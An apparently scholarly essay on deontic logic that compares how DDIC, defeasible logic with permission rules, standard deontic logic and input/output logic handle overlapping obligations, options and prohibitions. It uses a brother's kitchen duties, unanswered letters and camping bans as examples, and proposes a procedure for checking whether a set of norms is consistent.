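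The theorem covers only the shared act, but by the same rules the brother still has to cook vegetables. By R1, line 1 gives Obl(cook vegetables, Monday morning, n) unless the sister has said, at t₁ or later, that cooking vegetables or something broader is not obligatory. She has said only that helping cook is not obligatory, and helping cook is not broader than cooking vegetables. The duty to cook vegetables therefore holds in either order, and so does the duty to cook, which follows from it by R1.

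No statement defeats R4 or R2 when they are applied to helping cook itself, so helping cook is neither obligatory nor impermissible, and it remains optional by D1c. On Monday morning the brother has to cook vegetables, may choose whether to help cook, and does not have to help cook vegetables.

### When one of the norms is a prohibition

Suppose the sister had instead said "You cannot cook vegetables on Monday", along with "Helping cook in the morning is optional". Olson and colleagues prove in Theorem 12 that helping cook vegetables on Monday morning is then impermissible, again in either order. The proof applies R3 to the prohibition. Whoever helps cook vegetables cooks vegetables, so the prohibition also covers helping.

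The option does not defeat this step. It implies that helping cook is not impermissible, but helping cook is neither narrower than helping cook vegetables nor between that and cooking vegetables. The prohibition does not defeat the option either, because cooking vegetables is not broader than helping cook. The brother may therefore still help with the rice.

An option prevails over an obligation but not over a prohibition. The shared act is narrower than the acts that the two norms mention, so its status depends only on what each norm implies about narrower acts. An obligation implies nothing about them, an option implies that they are not obligatory, and a prohibition implies that they are impermissible. When an obligation overlaps with an option, the only conclusion is therefore that the shared act is not obligatory. When a prohibition overlaps with an option, the shared act is both impermissible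 and not obligatory, which is consistent because every impermissible act is also not obligatory.

The same reasoning applies when a prohibition overlaps with an obligation. If the brother must help cook but must not cook vegetables, then helping cook vegetables is impermissible and he has to help with something else. In each of these cases, the proof does not depend on how strict or important the norms are, or on how bad it would be to break them.

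The medical example has the same structure. Karli says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband". Olson and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that, under their newer set of rules, sharing the records is impermissible when it would upset him, whichever remark she made first.

### What the theorem does not prove

Theorem 11 proves that the brother does not have to help cook vegetables, but not that he may help. The proof uses only one half of the sister's second remark, that helping cook is not obligatory. Lines 3 and 4 would be the same if she had said only "You don't have to help cook", and she could have said that and then forbidden him to help.

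None of the four rules can supply the missing permission. Only R2 concludes that an act is not impermissible, and its conclusions are about broader acts, so it yields nothing about helping cook vegetables. Olson describes the result for narrower acts as a lack of knowledge.

Adding a third remark, "You cannot help cook vegetables," also shows the gap. In DDIC, this remark defeats neither of the other two. The brother still has to cook vegetables, helping cook is still optional, and helping cook vegetables is now impermissible. If Theorem 11 had proved that he may help cook vegetables, the third remark would have had to overturn an earlier conclusion.

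The 2026 rules have the opposite gap. Olson and colleagues designed them for a program that only checks whether a planned act is permissible, so the rules treat both obligations and options as permissions. These permissions do pass down to narrower acts unless a prohibition intervenes. The brother may therefore help cook vegetables, but the rules don't settle whether he must, because they don't distinguish "must" from "may". Olson and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences would be unsound under a possible-worlds semantics.

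### Four combinations

Standard deontic logic gives both halves of the answer, if one uses the two norms together. Let A stand for "the brother cooks vegetables" and B for "the brother helps cook", both on Monday morning. There are four combinations, and every possible world contains exactly one of them:

| Combination | Example | Does it occur in an ideal world? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | He helps his sister roast carrots. | Yes |
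| A and not B | He roasts carrots alone. | Yes |
| B and not A | He helps his sister boil rice. | No |
| Neither | He reads the newspaper. | No |

The obligation means that he cooks vegetables in every ideal world, which rules out the last two rows. The option requires at least one ideal world where he helps and at least one where he doesn't. Only the first two rows remain, so the world where he helps is in the first row and the world where he doesn't is in the second. This makes "A and B" true in some ideal world and false in another, so it is optional.

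A proof without worlds shows which assumptions the permission depends on:

1. Suppose that A ∧ B is impermissible, so that Obl(¬(A ∧ B)).
2. "Not both A and B" is equivalent to "if A, then not B", so Obl(A → ¬B).
3. A is obligatory. If a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, so is its "then" part, so Obl(¬B).
4. B is therefore impermissible. But B is optional, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

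This uses only the permissive half of the option. In general, if A is obligatory and B is permissible, doing both is permissible. The other half of the option ensures that doing both is not obligatory, by the same reasoning as in Theorem 11.

The obligation helps to establish the permission. If the sister had only made helping optional, her brother could not have concluded that he might help with the vegetables. Once he also has to cook vegetables, he cooks them on every acceptable morning when he helps. DDIC can't reproduce this argument because step 3 combines two norms, while each of the rules R1 to R4 starts from a single stated norm.

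The stronger conclusion depends on both norms holding without exception. Suppose a host tells a guest, "You have to drive home tonight," and "Wine is optional." In standard deontic logic, these imply that the guest may drink wine and drive home. But drinking and driving is forbidden, so the three norms can't all hold, and most people would conclude that wine is not optional for this guest. In DDIC, all three can hold. It doesn't imply that he may drink and drive, but it still classes wine as optional for someone who has to drive, which could lead him to drink a glass and then be unable to get home without doing something forbidden.

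### One act or two

The table of combinations also assumes that "he helps cook vegetables" is equivalent to "he cooks vegetables and he helps cook". Helping cook vegetables does involve both, but the brother can do both on Monday morning without helping cook vegetables. For example, he might roast carrots by himself at nine and help his sister with the rice at ten.

If such mornings are possible, the first row of the table covers two cases. In one he helps with the vegetables, and in the other he cooks vegetables alone and helps with something else. The obligation and the option together guarantee that at least one of these cases occurs in an ideal world, but they don't determine which. The sister could then consistently add that he must not help with the vegetables, as in the three remarks that DDIC accepts.

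Theorem 11 requires only that helping cook vegetables always involve helping cook, so it does not need the assumption. DDIC names each act separately, and the background knowledge specifies which acts are broader or narrower than others. To get the permission as well, one has to check that the shared act amounts to doing both things. This is true if the brother has time for only one dish, because any dish that either sibling cooks with the other's help is then the same dish, but it may not be true if he has a whole morning free.

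### What it means for the option to prevail

Olson and colleagues conclude that one should prefer the discretionary norm where it overlaps with an obligation. Elsewhere in their paper, preferring a norm often means that this norm defeats the other. For example, when a sister tells her brother "You must help cook vegetables" and later "You cannot cook vegetables", he no longer has a duty to help cook them.

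In the opening example, the option does not defeat the obligation. Under the option, helping cook vegetables is not obligatory, and the obligation implies nothing about that act that could conflict with this. Olson and colleagues remark that the two norms complement each other. However, a summary table in Olson's thesis lists this overlap as a conflict in which the later norm prevails if the option comes second. This contradicts the thesis's own proof that the two statements never conflict, which gives the same result in either order.

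The difference matters to anyone who resolves conflicts by rewriting norms, as some programs for multi-agent systems do. Suppose such a program mistook the overlap for a conflict and changed the obligation to "Cook vegetables, except by helping". A brother who helped his sister roast carrots would then have failed to do his duty. Under the original obligation, he would have done it, since helping cook vegetables is a way of cooking them. If he prefers not to help, he has to cook some vegetables by himself.

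## Checking whether an obligation and an option really conflict

The sister's two remarks are compatible because her brother can cook vegetables either with or without helping cook. In general, an obligation and an option really conflict exactly when the person can't fulfill the obligation while taking the option, or can't fulfill it while declining the option.

### Two possibilities

Let A be an act that someone has to do and B an act that is optional for him. The two norms can hold together exactly when, in the circumstances, he can do A with B and can also do A without B. This is a derivation from the truth conditions of standard deontic logic, not a published theorem. It has two halves:

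1. Suppose both norms hold. He then does B in at least one ideal world and omits it in at least one other. A is obligatory, so he does A in both. It is therefore possible to do A with B, and possible to do A without B.
2. Suppose both are possible. Then there is a world v where he does A and B, and a world u where he does A but not B. Let v and u be the only ideal worlds. He does A in both, so A is obligatory. He does B in v but not in u, so B is optional.

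Obl(A) and Opt(B) are consistent if and only if ◇(A ∧ B) and ◇(A ∧ ¬B), where ◇ means "it is possible in the circumstances that". Possibility here depends on the facts of the occasion, such as how many stoves there are, not on what the norms allow.

*Normative Inconsistency* (Payette 2017) reports a similar definition by von Wright, who thought that a rational norm-maker intends people to be able to follow the norms. He counted a set of norms as consistent if each permission, taken singly, is logically consistent with all the obligations together. He took permissions singly because nobody has to use two of them at once. An option contains two permissions, one to do B and one to omit it, so his definition, like the test above, requires two checks. The test above is stricter because it depends on what is possible in the circumstances, not only on logical consistency.

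Every partial overlap of acts passes the test. If A and B partially overlap, some act falls under both, so the agent can do A with B. He can also do A without B, because A is neither narrower than B nor the same act. This argument doesn't depend on whether he can do B without A, so an obligation to do a broader act also passes, as when the brother has to cook and may choose whether to help cook.

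| The obliged act A and the optional act B | Can he do A with B? | Can he do A without B? | True conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| overlap partly (cook vegetables; help cook) | yes | yes | no |
| A is broader (cook; help cook) | yes | yes | no |
| A is narrower (help cook; cook) | yes | no | yes |
| are the same (help cook; help cook) | yes | no | yes |
| exclude each other (spend the morning at the library; help cook) | no | yes | yes |

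### When only one way is left

Two acts may overlap only partly in general, but on a particular day it may be impossible to do one without the other. Suppose the kitchen has one stove and the sister will be cooking at it all Monday morning, so her brother cannot cook vegetables there without helping her. He then helps in every ideal world, so helping is obligatory and the option is gone, although she has not withdrawn it.

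The logicians Carmo and Jones accept a principle with the same consequence. According to *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026), they hold that whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context where it is true. On a morning with one stove, "he cooks vegetables" and "he helps cook vegetables" are true at the same worlds, so under this principle an obligation to do one is an obligation to do the other.

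In DDIC, one would represent the single stove by adding that whoever cooks vegetables helps cook, which makes cooking vegetables the narrower act. Olson and colleagues prove two theorems about cases where the obligatory act is narrower than the optional one, and in both the later norm prevails.

In Theorem 3, the option comes before the obligation. The sister says "Cooking on Monday is optional" and later "You must help cook in the morning." Her brother then has to help cook on Monday morning, and therefore has to cook. The option then means only that he does not have to cook vegetables, since he can help her with something else.

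In Theorem 4, the obligation comes before the option. She tells him "You must help cook on Monday" and later "Cooking in the morning is optional." He then does not have to help cook on Monday morning. The option also cancels everything else that follows from the obligation for that morning, so we can no longer infer that he has to help her in any way then. The obligation still holds in the afternoon.

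Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the obligation concerns the broader act. If the sister says "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional", her brother does not have to help cook, whichever she said first. Olson and colleagues argue that the two statements do not conflict, because an obligation to cook never implied an obligation to help. They therefore consider *lex specialis*, the principle that the more specific norm wins, irrelevant here, although designers of multi-agent systems usually use it to explain such results.

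The test explains why order matters in Theorems 3 and 4 but not in Theorem 2. If the brother helps cook, he is cooking, but he can also cook without helping.

In the kitchen with one stove, if the sister first makes helping optional and then tells him to cook vegetables, he has to help. If she first tells him to cook vegetables and later makes helping optional, DDIC's rules imply that he does not have to cook vegetables that morning. She may not have intended this, especially if she forgot about the stove. DDIC also cannot limit a link between acts to certain circumstances, so someone has to add the link for that morning and remove it afterwards.

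### Acts that exclude each other

Suppose a sister tells her brother, "You must spend Monday morning at the library" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional." He cannot do both. He is at the library in every ideal world, so he helps cook in none of them, and helping is impermissible.

Ross's classification of conflicts does not cover this pair, because each of his three kinds requires some act to fall under both norms, and no act counts both as spending the morning at the library and as helping cook. Olson and colleagues still define conflicts by these three kinds in their 2026 paper. In DDIC, a statement can defeat an inference only if both concern the same act or one concerns a broader act than the other, so neither norm affects the other. The rules imply that he has to be at the library and that helping cook is optional, even though he would break the obligation by helping.

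Adding an explicit prohibition on helping cook, which the library duty already implies, would only partly solve the problem. If the option came later, it would defeat the added prohibition but not the library duty, so the brother still could not help cook without breaking that duty.

Giving the omission its own name, such as "staying out of the cooking", works better. Whoever may choose whether to help may also choose whether to stay out, so one can record the sister's option as an option to stay out. Spending the morning at the library is narrower than staying out, so Theorems 3 and 4 apply. If the library duty is later, he has to stay out, and if the option is later, he does not have to go to the library that morning.

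### Overlapping circumstances

Suppose the sister says "You must help cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional." Both norms concern the same act, but their circumstances overlap only partly. Since partly overlapping acts never conflict, one might expect these norms to be compatible too.

The obligation and the option conflict on Monday morning, when the brother would have to help cook and also be free not to. An obligation extends to narrower circumstances but not to narrower acts, so cyclists who must wear a helmet must also wear it at night. This is because he can choose how to fulfil a duty but not whether it is Monday morning. An obligation that did not extend to narrower circumstances would be useless, because every real occasion has details that the norm does not mention.

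In Theorem 1, Olson and colleagues show that the later norm prevails when two norms about the same act conflict. They prove it for an obligation and a prohibition, "You must help cook on Monday" and "You cannot help cook in the morning", and state that it holds for all conflicts of this kind. For an obligation and an option, one can confirm this from the rules:

- If the option is later, it implies that helping cook in the morning is not obligatory. This defeats R1, the rule that would have extended the obligation to Monday morning, and R4 then yields that he does not have to help.
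- If the obligation is later, it defeats R4, and R1 yields that he has to help.

Each norm still holds where the other does not apply.

The later norm also prevails when one norm covers a narrower set of circumstances than the other. Suppose the sister says "Helping cook is optional on your birthday" and, a week later, "You must help cook every day." DDIC's rules imply that he has to help on his birthday. Many people would instead take her earlier remark as a standing exception, especially if she made it only a week before.

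The conflict disappears if "on Monday" means "at some time on Monday", because the day is then part of what the brother has to do, and he can do it in more than one way.

### "Some" and "each"

"You must cook vegetables" requires the brother to cook some vegetables, not all of them, whereas "You must answer my letters" normally requires him to answer every letter. English often leaves the listener to infer whether "some" or "all" is meant, but the difference affects whether an option is compatible with the duty.

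Suppose a sister goes abroad and tells her brother, "You must answer every letter," and "Answering advertisers is optional." If an advertiser has written, the brother cannot answer every letter without answering that one, so the two norms really conflict.

Someone who wrote the duty as ⟨sister, answer a letter, while she is abroad, obligatory⟩ would miss the conflict. Answering an advertiser's letter is narrower than answering a letter, so by Theorem 2 the two would not conflict. But under this version, the brother could also fulfil his duty by answering a single letter and throwing away the rest.

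It is better to put the letter into the circumstances:

- ⟨sister, answer it, a letter has arrived, obligatory⟩
- ⟨sister, answer it, a letter has arrived from an advertiser, optional⟩

The two norms now concern the same act in overlapping circumstances, so the later one prevails. If the option is the later norm, the brother may ignore advertisers but must still answer everyone else.

One could also treat answering every letter as a single large act. This act is narrower than answering the advertiser, because whoever answers every letter also answers the advertiser. This version reveals the conflict but resolves it badly, because by Theorem 4 a later option would cancel the whole obligation, and the brother would not have to answer anyone.

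A duty that covers each instance behaves much like a prohibition. "Answer every letter" amounts to "Leave no letter unanswered", and a prohibition on an act also covers every narrower form of that act, including leaving an advertiser's letter unanswered.

### Norms issued at the same moment

A list of house rules may come into force all at once, so that none of its rules is later than any other. Suppose such a list contains "You must help cook" and "Cooking is optional", both with the time stamp t. Helping cook is narrower than cooking, so this is a true conflict. The result follows from the time condition in DDIC's rules, t ≤ t<sub>x</sub> ≤ t<sub>n</sub>, where t is the time of the statement one reasons from, t<sub>x</sub> the time of a statement that might defeat the inference, and t<sub>n</sub> the present. Because t<sub>x</sub> may equal t, two statements made at the same moment can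 defeat inferences from each other:

1. R1 would make helping cook obligatory, unless the sister said at t or later that helping cook or something broader was not obligatory. At t she made cooking optional, so R1 does not apply.
2. R4 would make helping cook not obligatory, unless she said at t or later that helping cook was obligatory. She said so at t, so R4 does not apply either.

The rules therefore do not settle whether the brother has to help cook. They do imply that he may, since neither statement forbids it. The rules also leave the obligation unsettled when one of two simultaneous norms makes an act obligatory and the other makes it optional, in circumstances that partly overlap. If the circumstances are identical, the two statements contradict each other before any of the four default rules applies.

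Olson excludes such lists by assumption because he expects them to have several extensions, depending on which statement one considers first. For the house rules, however, the printed rules give only one extension. A statement defeats each inference, rather than a conclusion drawn from a statement, and both statements are present from the start, so the order in which one considers them makes no difference.

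Simultaneous norms cause no difficulty when they pass the test. For example, if the list makes cooking vegetables obligatory and helping cook optional, neither rule defeats any inference from the other.

When a prohibition and a narrower permission are simultaneous, the rules that Olson and colleagues published in 2026 oddly give a more lenient result if acts are forbidden by default than if they are allowed by default. Suppose the list says "Do not cook" and "You may help cook." Each norm can defeat the other only if it is strictly later, so neither does. The version of the rules for acts that are forbidden unless someone allows them starts from the permission, which nothing defeats, so the brother may help cook. The version for acts that are allowed unless someone forbids them starts from the prohibition, which nothing defeats, so he may not.

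### Several obligations together

Obligations that each leave an option open can remove it together. Suppose the sister says:

- "You must cook vegetables this morning."
- "You cannot cook alone."
- "Helping cook is optional."

Suppose also that her brother can cook with someone else only by helping her. The duty to cook vegetables is compatible with the option, because he could cook them with her or by himself. The ban on cooking alone is also compatible with it, because he could help her or not cook at all. But if he has to cook vegetables and cannot cook alone, he has to help, which conflicts with the option. Comparing the option with one obligation at a time does not reveal this conflict, and DDIC, whose default rules take one norm at a time, does not detect it.

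Silvestre and da Silva (2016), in *Verifying Conflicts among Multiple Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, give an example of the same kind with clothes. An agent must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. The agent can comply with any two of these norms but not all three. As far as they knew, all earlier methods compared norms only in pairs. Replacing the ban on red trousers with "Wearing red trousers is optional" gives an example with an option. The option is compatible with each of the other two norms, but those two norms together require red trousers.

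The guest who has to drive home and may choose whether to drink wine is in a similar position. Either the duty to drive or the ban on drinking and driving would leave that choice open on its own, but together they remove it.

The dinner guest's case also shows that a check has to cover a long enough period. Payette describes what Charles Hamblin called a quandary, a situation in which everything an agent can do is illegal. Some sets of norms let agents avoid quandaries only if they choose the right sequence of actions. When the guest sits down to dinner, he is not in a quandary, since he can still refuse the wine. If he accepts, he will be in one when it is time to go home. To find out whether wine is really optional for him, one has to check whether he can drink it and still fulfil all his obligations for the rest of the evening.

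### The procedure

These cases lead to a procedure for any set of obligations, prohibitions and options:

1. Collect the norms that apply on the occasion, including those stated for broader circumstances. Decide whether each duty covers every instance or only some instance.
2. List the facts that limit what the agent can do, such as acts that exclude each other or a shortage of stoves.
3. Combine all the obligations into one requirement, K, which is to fulfil every one of them. A prohibition counts as an obligation to omit the act.
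4. For each optional act B, check whether the agent can fulfil K while doing B, and whether he can fulfil K while omitting B.

An agent with a set of obligations K may also have the option to do or omit B. If he can fulfil K whether or not he does B, the option is compatible with his obligations. If he can fulfil K only by doing B, the obligations together make B obligatory. If he can fulfil K only by omitting B, they make it impermissible. If he cannot fulfil K either way, the obligations conflict among themselves.

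Žarnić calls consistency among obligations internal, and consistency between obligations and permissions external. One has to restore internal consistency before using the checks to learn anything about the options. Carmo and Jones also limit how obligations combine. Under their conditions, as presented in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, nothing impossible is obligatory, and two obligations combine into one only if the agent can fulfil both in the context.

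If every option passes, the whole set of norms is consistent. Each option has one possible world where the agent fulfils K and does the optional act, and another where he fulfils K and omits it. If we treat all these worlds as the ideal ones, every obligation holds because the agent fulfils K in all of them, and every option holds because its two worlds are among them. The options therefore don't need to be compared with one another.

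For 12 obligations and 8 options, the procedure takes 16 checks, two for each option. Comparing each option with each obligation separately would take 12 × 8 × 2 = 192 checks and would still miss the sister's three remarks about cooking. Silvestre and da Silva's program compares norms in pairs, then in groups of three, and so on up to the whole set. A set of 14 norms has 16,369 groups of two or more, and they report that the program took a "tremendous" amount of time on 14 norms about the same action. But an agent who can fulfil all the norms in a large group can also fulfil those in any part of it, so one check of all the obligations is enough to detect a conflict among them. Smaller groups need checking only to find out which norms are responsible.

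The figures 16 and 192 are numbers of checks, not measures of working time. A check against 12 obligations at once can take much longer than a check against one, and Silvestre and da Silva describe finding conflicts among many norms as NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast. To save time, their program first sorts norms by context, agent and action, then compares only those that match in all three. It would therefore never compare the duty to go to the library with the option to help cook, because the actions differ. Silvestre and da Silva acknowledge that the program finds only conflicts among norms with the same action.

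When a check fails, one still has to decide which norm to give up. If one obligation conflicts with one option, DDIC gives precedence to the later one. In the case of the sister's three remarks, her brother could restore consistency by dropping the option, the duty to cook vegetables or the ban on cooking alone. Silvestre and da Silva leave open whether the usual principles of precedence work for groups of norms like this.

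Options that pass the checks can each be used on their own, but not always in every combination. Suppose the sister says that her brother must either help cook or wash up, that helping cook is optional, and that washing up is optional. Both options pass because he may decline either task if he does the other, but he may not decline both.

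## Treating permissions as exceptions in other defeasible logics

DDIC, the calculus of Olson and colleagues, settles true conflicts by date. Other logics let whoever writes down the norms set the order of precedence. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) present one such logic in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*. It extends Defeasible Logic, a system of if-then rules whose conclusions hold unless a contrary rule blocks them. They designed it with legal rules in mind, where a permission often serves as an exception to a prohibition.

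### Rules, defeaters and strength

The logic has three kinds of rule, which Governatori and colleagues illustrate with sales contracts:

- Obligation rule: Order ⇒<sub>O</sub> Pay. Whoever places an order has to pay.
- Permission rule: Order, Creditor ⇒<sub>P</sub> ¬Pay. A customer to whom the seller owes the same amount may leave the bill unpaid.
- Defeater: SpecialOrder, PremiumCustomer ⤳ ¬PayBy7Days. This blocks the duty to pay within seven days for premium customers with special orders, but it supports no conclusion of its own.

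The user also states which rules are stronger than others. This superiority relation matters only when two rules conflict. For example, a 2009 Australian law forbids people from engaging in credit activities but permits those with a licence to do so. The ban becomes an obligation rule with no conditions, and the exception becomes a permission rule with the licence as its condition. The permission rule is the stronger of the two.

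Permissions need their own rules. Suppose U-turns at traffic lights are forbidden except where a sign allows them. If the exception were a stronger obligation rule, every driver who reached such a sign would have to make a U-turn. A defeater or a permission rule avoids this. Both work in much the same way against obligation rules, but only a permission rule can list several permissions in order of preference.

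Two rules conflict only if one supports an act, the other supports omitting the same act, and at least one of them is an obligation rule, so two permission rules never conflict. A discretionary norm can therefore be written as a pair of permission rules, one for doing the act and one for omitting it.

### The kitchen example as rules

The sister's two original remarks become three rules:

- r₁: Monday ⇒<sub>O</sub> vegetables
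- r₂: Morning ⇒<sub>P</sub> help
- r₃: Morning ⇒<sub>P</sub> ¬help

All three rules apply on Monday morning. None attacks another, because r₁ concerns a different act from the other two, which are both permission rules. Her brother has to cook vegetables, and he has explicit permission both to help cook and not to help.

No rule mentions helping to cook vegetables, so one cannot prove that he has to do it. Theorem 11 of Olson and colleagues gives the same answer, but the agreement is partly luck, because this logic treats "help cook vegetables" as a name unconnected with the other two acts. If the sister had forbidden him to cook vegetables, one still could not prove that he must not help cook them, whereas in DDIC he must not. To get that result here, one has to add a rule that connects the acts:

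O¬vegetables ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬help-vegetables

If he has to refrain from cooking vegetables, he then also has to refrain from helping to cook them.

Rules about different acts do not attack each other even when nobody could do both acts. A brother who has to spend the morning at the library still has permission to help cook. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, defend this treatment for pairs of obligations with an English shipping case from 1990. A company planned to use two ships for two contracts, and one of the ships sank. The company could not fulfil both contracts with the remaining ship, but the court still awarded damages for breach of the contract it dropped. So both obligations must have held. This defence does not extend to options, because an obligation that one cannot fulfil may still give someone a claim to compensation, while a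 permission that the brother cannot use without breaking a duty only misleads him.

### One act and three orders of strength

By contrast, "You must help cook on Monday" conflicts with "Helping cook in the morning is optional". As rules, these two remarks are:

- r₁: Monday ⇒<sub>O</sub> help
- r₂: Morning ⇒<sub>P</sub> help
- r₃: Morning ⇒<sub>P</sub> ¬help

The conflict is between r₁ and r₃. If no obligations or permissions are given as facts, the proof conditions of Governatori and colleagues come to this:

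- An act is obligatory if an applicable obligation rule supports it and every applicable rule for omitting it is weaker than some applicable rule for doing it. To overcome a permission rule or a defeater, the stronger rule has to be an obligation rule.
- An act is explicitly permitted if an applicable permission rule supports it and every applicable obligation rule for omitting it is weaker than some applicable rule for doing it.

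The same conditions apply to omissions, with "doing" and "omitting" exchanged. They give the following results for Monday morning:

| Stronger rule | Can one prove that he must help? | Can one prove explicit permission to decline? |
|---|---|---|
| r₃, the permission to decline | no | yes |
| r₁, the obligation | yes | no |
| neither | no | no |

In the first row, r₃ is stronger than r₁, the only obligation rule for helping, so the obligation fails and the permission to decline succeeds. In the second row, r₁ is stronger than r₃ and the results are reversed. In the last row, both proofs fail because each needs a superiority that the user has not supplied. He has explicit permission to help in all three cases, because no rule obliges him to stay out.

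The logic leaves open which rule should be stronger. Ranking the later rule higher gives the same result as DDIC in this example, but one could equally rank rules by specificity or by the authority behind them. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all the conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. But the program compares only rules with opposite conclusions about the same act, so it does not check whether the brother can fulfil all his obligations while taking or declining an option.

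### Does a missing obligation amount to permission?

If neither rule is stronger, the brother has no provable duty to help and no explicit permission to decline. Governatori and colleagues say he has a weak permission to decline, because they count an act as weakly permitted whenever the logic refutes the obligation to omit it. In their example, one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is stronger, entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

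Whether he has an explicit or a weak permission can affect his other duties. Suppose the sister adds, "If you may decline, tell me beforehand." We can write this as the rule P¬help ⇒<sub>O</sub> tell. The condition P¬help requires an explicit permission, so he has to tell her if r₃ is stronger, but not if neither rule is stronger. If she had said "If you don't have to help, tell me beforehand", he would have to tell her in both cases. Governatori and colleagues mention that one could change the logic so that a weak permission also satisfies P¬help.

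*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori 2024) shows that the standard methods of reasoning with exceptions named in its title yield no weak permission when two obligations conflict and neither prevails. Its example is based on the *Sea Watch 3*, a charity's ship that the Italian government banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. Maritime law requires ships to assist nearby vessels in distress. In the example, a ship that is permitted to refrain from assisting must alert the authorities and keep clear. A crew that alerts the authorities but stays to help has broken the duty to keep clear only if the unresolved conflict gives it permission to refrain, because otherwise it had no such duty.

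One of the methods represents each possible conclusion as an argument that may attack others. By default, there is an argument that any given act is weakly permitted. An argument for an obligation to omit the act attacks it, and it cannot attack back. Governatori's theorem covers only two clashing obligations, but his definitions can also be applied to r₁ and r₃:

1. "He must help" and "He has explicit permission to decline" attack each other.
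2. "He must help" also attacks "He has weak permission to decline".
3. Under grounded semantics, one first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on. None of these three arguments ever qualifies.
4. Under stable semantics, one looks for sets of arguments that do not attack each other but attack every argument outside the set. There are two. He must help according to one, and he may decline according to the other. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both contain, which is that he may help.

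So one cannot prove that he must help, or that he has even a weak permission to decline. The well-founded semantics of logic programming gives a similar result for two clashing obligations. It assigns a third truth value, "undefined", to both obligations and both weak permissions.

Governatori concludes that these methods cannot properly model reasoning about norms. Governatori and Mullins give a reason from legal practice. A judge may have to decide whether an act was permitted because a further duty depends on the answer, and cannot leave the question open. They therefore hold that when two obligations conflict and neither prevails, both the act and its omission are permitted. This argument works well for courts but less well for the brother, who can ask his sister what she meant. If he treats the unresolved conflict as permission, he may skip something she still expects of him.

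### Camping on Tuesdays

Governatori and Mullins also consider whether legal obligations obey inheritance. The logician Lou Goble thinks they do. He imagines a law against camping on public streets at any time, and remarks that a camper would have a poor defence in saying that the law never mentioned Thursday night. The philosopher John Broome replies that the camper has broken the law against camping at any time, so there need not be a law against camping on Thursday.

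Governatori and Mullins support Broome with an example in which a second norm permits camping on Tuesday. Anyone who never camps does not camp on Tuesday. If inheritance had no exceptions, the general ban would imply an obligation not to camp on Tuesday, which would contradict the permission. They think it safest to conclude that there is no such obligation, and suggest that legal systems probably use inheritance as a default:

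Obl(X) ∧ (X → Y) ⇒ Obl(Y)

On Thursday nothing defeats the default, so the camper must not camp. On Tuesday the more specific permission defeats it.

This gives Goble the verdict he wanted about Thursday while allowing the exception for Tuesday. But it does not refute strict inheritance, because a defender could say the permission amends the ban, so the law now forbids camping except on Tuesdays. Inheritance then causes no contradiction.

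Another difficulty is that the default rule stops the ban from extending to Tuesday but leaves the obligation never to camp in place, because the permission concerns a different act. Someone who camps on Tuesday therefore uses a permission and breaks the ban at the same time. Governatori and Mullins accept a similar combination in a forest where nobody may light a fire and rangers must use a gas burner for any fire they light. But a ranger can obey both rules by lighting no fire, whereas a permission to camp is useless if the only way to obey the law is not to camp.

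One can avoid the difficulty by treating Tuesday as a circumstance. The ban becomes ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬camp, the permission becomes Tuesday ⇒<sub>P</sub> camp, and the permission is stronger, so on Tuesdays there is no obligation not to camp. DDIC also avoids the difficulty if the permission is later than the ban. The permission defeats the inference that camping as such is impermissible, but camping on each of the other days remains impermissible.

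### Whether specificity is a red herring

Olson and colleagues call *lex specialis* a red herring because they think inheritance and the order of the statements explain its apparent successes. The camping case supports this if the council issues its ban in January and its permission for Tuesday camping in March. The permission then prevails in DDIC because it is later, and under *lex specialis* because it is more specific.

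The two approaches disagree if the permission comes first. By Theorem 7 of Olson and colleagues, a later general ban removes an earlier specific permission. One can see why from two of DDIC's default rules:

1. R3 extends the ban from camping to camping on Tuesday unless a statement at least as late as the ban defeats it. The permission is earlier, so it does not.
2. R2 would keep Tuesday camping permissible unless a later statement forbade it or something broader. The January permission is now followed by a ban on all camping, so R2 fails.

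Under *lex specialis*, the campers' permission for Tuesdays still holds. Governatori and Mullins give no dates for the two norms and say only that the more specific one defeats the default, so their answer would presumably be the same whichever norm came first.

Neither answer suits every case. If a town has long allowed market traders to camp on Tuesdays and then passes a general ban without mentioning them, a lawyer could argue that their permission survives, citing the traditional maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. But if the sister says in spring "You may help cook" and in autumn "I don't want you cooking here", her brother would normally assume that she has changed her mind. DDIC is meant to infer what one person now believes, and her later remark is better evidence of that, whereas statutes usually remain in force until someone repeals them.

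*Lex specialis* matters when the norms conflict and the general one is later. It makes no difference when the norms do not conflict, as with a duty to cook and an option to help cook, or when the specific norm is the later one.

### Permissions in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic, which represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory if a is the case. The logic takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. Explicit permissions are pairs of the same form in a separate list. In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre study this treatment of permission across sixteen versions of the logic.

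In this method, x is weakly permitted if the obligations do not yield ¬x, and strongly permitted if it follows from all the obligations together with at most one explicit permission. Let m stand for Monday morning. The kitchen example then has one obligation, (m, vegetables), and two permissions, (m, help) and (m, ¬help). Adding the first permission to the obligation yields "vegetables and help", so the brother has strong permission to do both. Adding the second yields "vegetables and not help", so he also has strong permission to cook vegetables without helping. The obligation alone does not yield "help". Because the method combines the obligation with a permission, it supplies the permission missing from Theorem 11.

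Makinson and van der Torre's dynamic permission gives the same result. An act is dynamically permitted if a new prohibition on it would also forbid something explicitly permitted. By the same reasoning as in standard deontic logic, forbidding the brother to do both would forbid him to help, so doing both is dynamically permitted.

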